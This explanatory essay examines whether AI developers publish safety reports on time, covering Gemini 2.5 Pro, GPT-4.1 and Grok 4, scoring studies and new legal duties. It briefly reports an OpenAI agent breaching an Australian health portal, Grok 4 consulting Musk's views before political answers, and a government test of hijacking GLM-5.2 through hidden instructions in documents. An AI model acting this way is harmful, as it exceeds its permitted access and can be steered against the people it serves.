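A company in the Global Compact knows when its next report is due. An AI developer owes a report whenever it releases a sufficiently advanced model. Whether it owes a report therefore depends on what counts as advanced, and when the report is due depends on what counts as a release. Google and OpenAI both relied on these definitions in 2025, when critics asked where their reports were.

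### What a model report contains

In a model report, the developer describes which dangers it tested for, how the model did, and what safeguards it added. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, for example, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the ability to improve AI systems. An internal advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any of these areas. The thresholds come from OpenAI's safety framework, and model reports are the main evidence outsiders have of how a company applies its framework.

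Specific results are the most useful part of a safety report because readers can compare them with the next model's. For example, the 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model solved 5 of 8 easy hacking tasks, 13 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. A general assurance that Google tests its models rigorously would not allow this comparison.

Even specific results are hard to follow over time, because developers change their tests. In April 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro broke its safety rules on image questions 4.2 percentage points less often than an older model. In May it put the improvement for the same model at 0.8 points. For text questions, the reported improvement rose from 3.6 points to 7.0. Google said that it had introduced better tests and that the new figures weren't comparable with the old ones.

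A safety report can also contain results from a different version of the model than the one the company deployed. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) notes that OpenAI drew criticism for this in December 2024.

### Promises without a deadline

In July 2023 Google, OpenAI and several other companies made voluntary commitments to the US government. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover safety tests, important limitations, effects on society such as bias, and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. Companies may leave out results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

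The promise applies only to models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". "Current" could mean July 2023 or the day of each release. If it means July 2023, practically every leading model since then needs a report, because those models have been better than GPT-4 and Claude 2, which the text gives as examples of the frontier. If it means the day of release, only a model that is better than all its rivals needs a report, and a developer that always came a close second would never have to publish one.

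Google also accepted a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and the Seoul pledge in May 2024. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) explains that both include a promise to report publicly on what models can and can't do. Neither sets a deadline for the report. The Seoul pledge is somewhat broader than the White House one because it also covers models that only match the most advanced ones.

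### Why timing matters

When a company publishes a safety report after releasing a model, nobody outside the company can use it to influence the decision to release. The company may have had the results in time, but experts who think the tests were too easy or the results worrying can object only once the model is in use.

In practice, outsiders have no time to object before a model's launch, whether the safety report comes out that day or later. But a launch-day report proves that the company had finished the tests it describes by then. With a late report, readers have to take the company's word that it finished the tests before launch.

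The delay matters more for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. If a company runs a model only on its own servers, it can withdraw the model or add safeguards after a bad result, but it can't do either for copies that other people have downloaded.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free from 25 March 2025, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that Google's announcement did not mention safety. Nolan and Kahn thought that the White House commitments almost certainly covered the model, because Google claimed it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

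On 2 April Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". But the next day its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that Google hadn't published a model card because it considered the release "experimental".

Google published the first card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), on 16 April, 22 days after the release. In it, Google said it had run dangerous-capability tests, but gave no results for them and promised a further report "soon". According to TIME, fuller information followed only on 28 April. By 27 June, Google had also published a technical report on the whole model family, and its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025) refers readers to that report.

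The "experimental" label is a weak excuse for not publishing a safety report. The White House promise covers "public releases" and has no exception for experiments, and Google was making the model widely available to American college students while still calling it a preview. OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" and still published its *GPT-4.5 System Card*. The label can also mean that a report never appears. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote explains that Google released that model only as an experiment.

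Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). It has a point if the commitments are read literally, because they set no deadline for publishing reports. In August, 60 British lawmakers nevertheless accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish its reports on a set timeline. Google replied that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had checked Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it didn't make clear whether they had done so before the release.

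Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested two explanations for the first model card's lack of detail. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have decided to withhold the results until every user had access to the model.

Google's updated card from May partly supports the first explanation. Google sets a "critical capability level" for each danger and a lower alert threshold as an early warning. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before its next round of tests will stay below the critical level. Google wrote that tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. So Google could have released Gemini 2.5 under its own framework without waiting for new test results.

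In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards, so the early-warning system arguably worked as intended. But the public had been using the model for about a month or more before Google published this result, and the model card doesn't say when the tests took place. The April version of the card described a range of evaluations as taking place "prior to release". The same passage in the May version omits those words, though this may be only a stylistic edit.

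### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model", so it wouldn't get its own system card.

The benchmark scores mostly support OpenAI's description. According to the companies' own figures, which Google collected in its Gemini cards, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both already on the market, scored 63.8% and 70.3%. GPT-4.1 also trailed both models on graduate-level science questions. If the frontier moves with each release, the White House text did not commit OpenAI to publishing a report on GPT-4.1.

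But GPT-4.1 was an advance for OpenAI, whose GPT-4.5 had scored only 38.0% on the same software test. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told TechCrunch that such improvements made a safety report even more important, because a more sophisticated model could pose a higher risk. OpenAI had found some risks in the older GPT-4o, though below the level at which it would have held the model back. Kahn and Nolan worried that, without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the more capable GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

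OpenAI's reading fits the wording of its promise but not the purpose. A model's danger depends on what it can do, so the existence of a better model doesn't make it safe. A short report with the few safety results that mattered would have been a fair compromise. OpenAI partly did this on 14 May, when it opened a website with a selection of its safety results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the site covered GPT-4.1.

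OpenAI did later publish a system card for a minor update. The *GPT-5.1 System Card*, an addendum to an earlier card, gives new safety figures for two versions of the model and adds tests of how they respond to users with signs of psychosis or unhealthy emotional dependence. A short report on an incremental model is evidently feasible.

### Grok 4

xAI presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, in an hour-long demonstration described in Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). It couldn't easily have argued that this wasn't a frontier model, since Elon Musk was telling viewers that Grok 4 was "better than Ph.D. level" in everything. It published no model report and, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, didn't answer when Fortune asked whether one existed.

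xAI hadn't joined the White House commitments, so only the Seoul pledge applied. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, denied that it had skipped testing and wrote that it had run dangerous-capability tests, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly.

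Users soon found that when they asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a political subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering. xAI acknowledged this and changed the model's instructions. A safety report might not have revealed the behaviour, but without one, outsiders could not tell whether xAI had looked for it.

xAI published its first model card in August, together with its finished safety framework. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* was unimpressed by both. To guard against loss of control, xAI required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a single test, which the blog considered almost irrelevant to catastrophic risk. For misuse, xAI's rule was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions. An edit to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that xAI hadn't said whether it met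 that threshold.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 25 March 2025 | 14 April 2025 | 9 July 2025 |
| First published safety results | 16 April (22 days) | 14 May (30 days), on a general website | August (three to eight weeks) |
| Full report | By 27 June (94 days) | None planned | August, in the company's first model card |
| Company's explanation | "Experimental" release | "Not a frontier model" | None |

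Google, xAI and OpenAI would all fail a test that required a safety report by launch day. Under a filing rate, which counts late reports, only OpenAI would fail, and its model was the least advanced of the three for its time.

### Reports on the 2026 releases

Google's list of model cards had 16 Gemini entries with 2026 dates by early November, including small, cheap models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The list gives the date on which Google last changed each card. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is 27 June 2025, ten weeks after the first card. A card dated on its model's launch day must therefore have been published on time, but one with a later date may also have been on time and revised later.

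| Model | Launch | Date on the developer's card | On time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | Not established | 7 April 2026 | Unknown |
| Grok 4.5 | 9 July 2026 | No card at launch, according to one weak source | Probably not, if the source is right |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, with restricted access | 13 October 2026 (latest version) | Unknown |

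iClarified's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (2026) gives the launch date for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) gives the one for Gemini 4 Argon. Google may have published a card for Argon on 30 September and revised it two weeks later. If it didn't, it could still argue that a model open only to selected users isn't yet a "public release". That argument would be stronger than the one it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use.

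xAI has published more than it did in 2025. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it covers malicious use, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But this may not be voluntary, since xAI (2025) had revised its framework in December and described it as complying with California's new AI law.

Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, wrote that the company, by then part of SpaceX, launched its next major model, Grok 4.5, without a model card, which would be a step back. The article calls its author a "Forkast mind", which suggests an AI system may have written it, so the claim needs confirmation before anyone counts it as a missed report.

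### A count of 857 Chinese models

The research firm SemiAnalysis made a much larger count in October 2026. According to The Indian Express, the firm examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek.

| | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
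| Published it by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Published no safety information | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably came with some safety information that didn't meet SemiAnalysis's definition. Under that definition, the developer had to publish a figure or a substantive finding about a named model, on a subject such as harmful answers, privacy, attempts to bypass its safeguards or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the developer had trained the model to be safe wasn't enough.

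This definition helps explain an apparent contradiction about DeepSeek. According to Futurism, when Boaz Barak of OpenAI criticised the missing report on Grok 4, he named DeepSeek among the developers that customarily publish model cards. DeepSeek publishes technical reports and describes its safety testing in a general document, but a company can publish these documents without giving a safety result for a particular model.

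SemiAnalysis also didn't apply a company's safety results for its main model to the model's other sizes, as Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explained. If a developer released a large model with seven smaller versions and published safety results only for the large one, SemiAnalysis would count one result for eight releases, or 12.5%, while a count of main models would give 100%. The stricter method is defensible because a smaller or specially trained version can behave differently from the original. But most readers care mainly about the large model, which is likely to be the most dangerous.

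But counting every size can't easily explain a figure as low as 3.6%. If every main model had a published result and none of its variants did, each would need about 27 variants to produce that rate. SemiAnalysis counted 741 product models and 116 research models. Excluding the research models would raise the rate to only 4.2%, even if all 31 results belonged to products.

Most of these releases weren't covered by any promise to report, so the 3.6% is not a filing rate. Of the nine companies, only MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed the Seoul pledge, which applies only to frontier models. The count also starts in 2021, three years before the pledge. SemiAnalysis warned against using its figures to rank the companies by safety, because the companies name and number their versions differently. It also stressed that a company may have run tests without publishing the results.

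SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American developers. Its 3.6% covers every variant in one country, while the impression that American companies usually publish a card is based on their best-known models. A comparable American count would have to include GPT-4.1, which had no report at launch, and its smaller versions. It would also need a rule for cards that cover several models, such as the one Google lists for four Gemini audio models. The American rate might well be higher, but nobody can tell by how much without doing the count.

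The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public results on all three of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This finding doesn't depend on how many model sizes a company releases. The test is demanding, since a developer that covers only two of the three fails it, but the leading American frameworks concentrate on these dangers.

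Outsiders can supply some of the missing results. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, noted that Z.ai had reported nothing on agent security for its model GLM-5.2. It then tested whether an attacker could hijack the model with instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents. But outsiders usually test models after release, so their results have the same timing problem as a late report.

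### Has reporting grown or shrunk?

In April 2025 TechCrunch wrote that leading developers appeared to have lowered their reporting standards in recent months. It cited Google's delay and OpenAI's release of its deep research tool weeks before the tool's safety report. Nolan and Kahn also cited Meta, whose report on its Llama 4 model drew criticism for its brevity. Bankston described a "race to the bottom" as companies rushed their models to market.

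These failures are real, but they don't show that reporting is getting worse. Developers release more models than they used to, so the number of missing reports can rise even if the share of models with a report stays the same. A missing report is also easier to notice once most companies publish reports.

Google's long list of model cards, OpenAI's addendum for GPT-5.1 and xAI's card for Grok 4.20 suggest that safety reporting has improved since mid-2025, at least at companies that had attracted bad publicity. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to 8 November, found that companies outside the top group remained far behind on basic transparency. The index covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether they were catching up.

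To measure a trend, researchers would need to choose a fixed group of developers and a rule for which releases count, then calculate the share of reports published on time each year. SemiAnalysis could already do this for China because it recorded when each of the 857 models in its dataset first appeared.

### Incidents after release

A model report can't cover what happens after it is published. In September 2026 the Australian government said that an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks largely on its own, had breached a government health portal. The breach involved Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later.

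The 2023 White House commitments wouldn't have settled whether that delay was too long. Companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, but the text sets no time limit and doesn't require companies to tell the victim of an incident. A delay can be reasonable while a company works out what its system did, but in the meantime the operator of a breached portal has no chance to check what the agent saw or changed.

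## Studies that score AI developers on their commitments

Outsiders can check whether an AI company has published a document such as a safety framework or a model report. But AI companies have also promised to protect their models from theft, let outsiders test them and study the harm the models might do to society. Researchers judge promises like these by breaking them into smaller items and awarding points for each.

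### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies agreed to the commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies intended to keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody had the job of monitoring compliance.

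The September signatories accepted a slightly different text. It drops the comparison with the industry frontier and covers any model more powerful than the company's own best, so Cohere's promise applies to such a model even if OpenAI has a better one.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments. They turned each of 30 passages from the eight commitments into a yes-or-no indicator worth one point.

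| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on capabilities, limitations and safety | 7 | 64% |
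| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the passage describes. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, press reports, outside tests and anything published after 31 December 2024. They collected blog posts, technical reports and policies by hand, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they missed.

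The average score was 52% in the published abstract and 53% in an earlier version that Wang and colleagues posted. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off date, scored lowest, with four points.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), though two people who each gave out half the points at random would agree about 50% of the time. The whole team then settled the other 117 by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague. For example, they include "protecting children" without explaining how. But the researchers published every score with its justification, so a critic can change a score and recalculate the result.

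The average score for protecting model weights depends on the score given to one software company, Palantir. The table in the earlier version gives Palantir all three points, which makes the average 23%. The text of both versions lists it among 11 companies with no points, which makes the average 17%, the figure in the abstract.

Both figures are low, but they don't show that most companies leave their models unprotected, since a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. Some of the 16 hardly develop models of their own, so they have few weights to steal. Meta and Stability AI, which also scored zero, have built their reputations partly on models that anyone can download, though they may still have unreleased ones to protect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three. They described some of their precautions without obvious harm,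 so other companies probably could too.

The 92% average for marking AI-generated content is too high because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. Anthropic, for example, earned four points for a promise that didn't apply to it. Among the eight companies that do make such models, the average was 84%. Without this commitment, the overall average falls from 53% to 47%.

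### Who published safety results

Of the eight commitments, only the sixth is a disclosure commitment. For the other seven, companies promised to do something but not to publish evidence that they had done it. The sixth accounts for seven of the 30 indicators, and one of these asks whether the company reported its safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues gave the point to five companies:

- Amazon
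- Anthropic
- Google
- Meta
- OpenAI

That is 5 out of 16, or 31%. By contrast, all 16 companies received the point for reporting what their models can do, which they presumably would have advertised anyway.

The 31% is roughly a filing rate for safety results, based on each company's leading model at the end of 2024. It may be too low, because companies that hardly develop models may not have had to report. It may also be too high, because companies needed only modest evidence to get the point. Amazon got it for reporting that it had tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. On a separate indicator for adversarial testing, Amazon got no point because it had described its methods but not the results. SemiAnalysis required a figure or a substantive finding in its count of Chinese models, so it might not have accepted the statement that earned Amazon its point for safety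 evaluations.

In the same table, companies earned an average of 64% of the points for public reporting, but only Anthropic earned all seven, a completeness rate of 1 out of 16, or 6%. OpenAI, which ranked first overall, earned five. It missed the points for reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses, while IBM and Nvidia earned both. The overall ranking would therefore mislead a reader who wants to know which companies publish what they promised.

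### Early and late signatories

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and those that signed in September scored 44.6%. The difference is even larger for safety evaluations. Five of the seven July signatories reported them, and none of the eight September signatories did.

The July signatories' two extra months can hardly explain their higher scores, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off date. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Six of the seven July signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they took the top six places with an average of 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. So signing early doesn't seem to have been enough by itself for a high score, though one company is weak evidence.

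Forum membership also raised a company's score directly, because Wang and colleagues counted it as evidence that the company shares information about risks. It added at most seven percentage points (two indicators), while the gap between members and the other ten companies was 34 points. The members were also mostly large companies at the frontier, with more staff to write reports and more outsiders watching them. The study can't separate these explanations.

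### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. A developer gets one point for each item it discloses in enough detail.

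| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised |
| Where the information came from | Public documents | Reports that all 14 companies prepared | Companies' reports for seven, researchers' searches for six |

The rise in 2024 was partly due to the new method, in which the researchers asked companies to fill in a report. Each company that had been in the first edition published information it had never released before, and companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. The public still gained from these disclosures, which suggest that many companies had been silent mainly because nobody had asked them in a convenient form.

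The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators and made several others stricter. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) still presented the result as a decline, while Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) warned readers that the criteria had changed. The 2025 edition was still the latest when Exame wrote in October 2026.

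The companies in the index also changed in 2025, when Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, and Meta must have scored about 30, because losing 29 points halved its score. So the four newcomers averaged about 22 and the nine returning companies about 49. On this rough estimate, the newcomers account for about half of the fall from 58 to 41. The departure of at least five companies from the 2024 edition also affects the comparison.

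Following the same companies over time gives a better idea of the trend. Wan and colleagues list how many points six companies lost between 2024 and 2025: Amazon two, Anthropic five, Google six, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so their losses may partly reflect the missing reports. OpenAI and Meta submitted reports in both years and still lost 14 and 29 points. The new indicators applied to every company, so they can't easily explain why Meta lost so many more points than Amazon.

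Changes in the indicators cannot explain all of the decline, because companies stopped publishing specific facts. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all placed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little reason to aim high. If unravelling worked, the better companies in the middle would keep disclosing more to distinguish themselves from the worse ones. Instead they seem content to stay there, which suggests that few customers penalise them for what they leave out. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions than ordinary users do.

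### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes an index that covers far more than disclosure. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. A panel of seven academics and campaigners, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero). The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the six area scores.

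| Company | Overall | Previous grade | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F | No |
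| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | D- | F | No |

Existential safety means preparing for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, including planning how to keep them under control. All nine companies scored lower on this than on information sharing, so the overall grade understates how much they publish.

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. Some companies scored lower than in the previous edition, in winter 2025, but it is uncertain whether they did worse, because the assessment also changed. The institute kept 35 indicators and added two, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents, as well as a new reviewer. xAI had answered the previous survey but not this one, and answering is itself an indicator.

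The panel found that the four leading companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development, which is its most relevant finding for disclosure commitments. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still came first overall and got the best grade for its safety framework, a B-. The grade is based on how a company's current practices compare with the reviewers' standard, so a company that started far enough ahead can withdraw a prominent promise and still lead the ranking.

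Signing a promise can raise a company's score even if the company doesn't keep it. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had no published safety framework, but the reviewers gave them some credit for having signed relevant commitments. Z.ai and Mistral had signed the Seoul pledge, which required them to publish one. A filing rate would instead count both as signatories that had not published.

### Silence and inaction look the same

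Under the method of Wang and colleagues, a company that searches for employees who might steal model weights gets a point if it describes the programme in a published policy. If it keeps the programme secret, it gets zero, the same score as a company with no such programme.

Some companies probably had insider-threat programmes that they did not disclose. Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic was the only company to describe one for its models. But Apple, Google and Microsoft have had trade secrets to protect for decades, so they very likely watch for insider threats too, though possibly not with model weights in mind.

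The Future of Life Institute's survey collected information that a search of public documents would have missed. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their whistleblower protection policies, but Meta and Google DeepMind gave the institute details of theirs when it asked. A study limited to public documents could not have distinguished those two from companies with no policy. However, the institute can't verify the survey answers and has to assume that companies tell the truth.

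A company that promises to publish something breaks that promise by staying silent. A score of zero is therefore good evidence of a reporting gap under the sixth White House commitment, but weak evidence about the security of model weights, which a company can protect without saying so. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did to keep each part. This would turn the other seven commitments into disclosure commitments.

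### Weights and items that nobody promised

The White House study gives equal points to very different disclosures, which implies that they are equally important. A company gets one point for listing what its model is good at, which is ordinary marketing, and one for publishing its safety evaluations, which may reveal that the model can help someone build a weapon.

Different weights would change some of the results. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, regardless of how many indicators it has, the average falls from 53% to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google, by 74% to 72%. OpenAI stays first and Apple last, so the top and bottom ranks are more reliable than the order in between.

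The Future of Life Institute lets the reviewers decide how much each indicator matters within an area, rather than using fixed weights. This prevents a trivial indicator from counting as much as a serious one, but readers can't see how each reviewer weighed them. The six areas count equally, although existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten.

A low score shows that a company broke a promise only if the company made that promise. The main strength of the White House study is that all its indicators come from a text the companies had accepted. The transparency index includes many facts that no company has promised to publish, such as a model's energy use, so its average of 41 is not a compliance rate. SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks are not compliance rates either.

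The AI Safety Index covers both companies' commitments and their policy positions. One indicator concerns the Seoul pledge. Another is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that disagrees with the ban breaks no commitment by refusing to sign.

### The graders and the companies' replies

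In a summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute (2026) describes its aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". It also runs public campaigns on AI. Its advocacy doesn't make the grades wrong, but outsiders can't check them as they can check BankTrack's counts of bank reports. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the seven reviewers agreed or whether one or two severe graders lowered the average.

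The reviewers' views matter most where they had to judge quality. They called companies' efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate". A reader who thinks the danger is remote might dispute that judgment, but not the fact that Mistral has published no safety framework.

The scoring studies aren't fully independent of each other either. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and the White House study borrowed its method from the index. Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finished that year's scores, and Bommasani reviewed Klyman's contributions. The AI Safety Index took its indicators for safety frameworks, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI, so its low grades for frameworks don't independently confirm the low scores that SaferAI's researchers gave.

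Companies have often rated their own compliance more favorably than outside researchers have. Meta said it had kept the White House commitment on sharing information because it publishes material about its models. Wang and colleagues counted this material as public reporting, but required something beyond public disclosure for information sharing. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not state that these cover its AI systems. Both companies may be right, since the commitments are vague, but neither supplied the evidence needed to settle the question. Anthropic made checking easier by publishing a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken.

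Mistral objects that the AI Safety Index does not suit open models. This is fair for some indicators, such as one that covers whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is much harder once anyone can download the model. But openness can't explain most of Mistral's result, since Alibaba also releases open models and scored higher. In the 2025 transparency index, developers of open models tended to score better than others, yet Mistral was among the bottom three. Mistral also promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, which a company can do whether or not its models are open.

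## Legal reporting duties and outside audits for AI developers

Companies that missed the Seoul deadline in February 2025 did not break the law, because their commitments were voluntary. California and the European Union now legally require some of what the companies promised, and New York and Illinois will follow. These laws let companies decide much of what their reports contain, and only Illinois will require an independent audit every year.

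### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" for transparency and public protection. The finding includes no figures, but the counts of Seoul signatories support it.

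The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If such a developer and its affiliates also have yearly revenue above $500 million, it counts as a large developer and must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification
- publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time it releases the model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators
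- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days

Smaller developers of frontier models must produce a much shorter model report, with basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. The law's penalty clause applies only to large developers.

The law's definitions would settle most of the 2025 disputes about late model reports. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google could hardly have used that exception for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use for free. OpenAI's duty to report on GPT-4.1 would depend on how much computing power it used to train the model, not on whether better models existed. But developers often keep that number secret, so outsiders may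 not know whether the law covers a particular model. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered.

SB 53 is less strict about content. A framework must address ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards and outside testing, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company could set a very high risk threshold and still comply. It may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger public safety. If it does, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. These redaction rules are stricter than the Seoul pledge, which lets a company omit sensitive details without telling readers.

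A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a misleading statement, or breaks its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for this penalty. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The larger company would probably worry more about bad publicity from a lawsuit than about the fine.

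### The EU's duties and code of practice

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, adopt a copyright policy and keep technical documentation for regulators and business customers, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that the American state laws have a higher threshold and therefore cover fewer models.

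In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they meet their legal duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have the same duties and must show that they comply in another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

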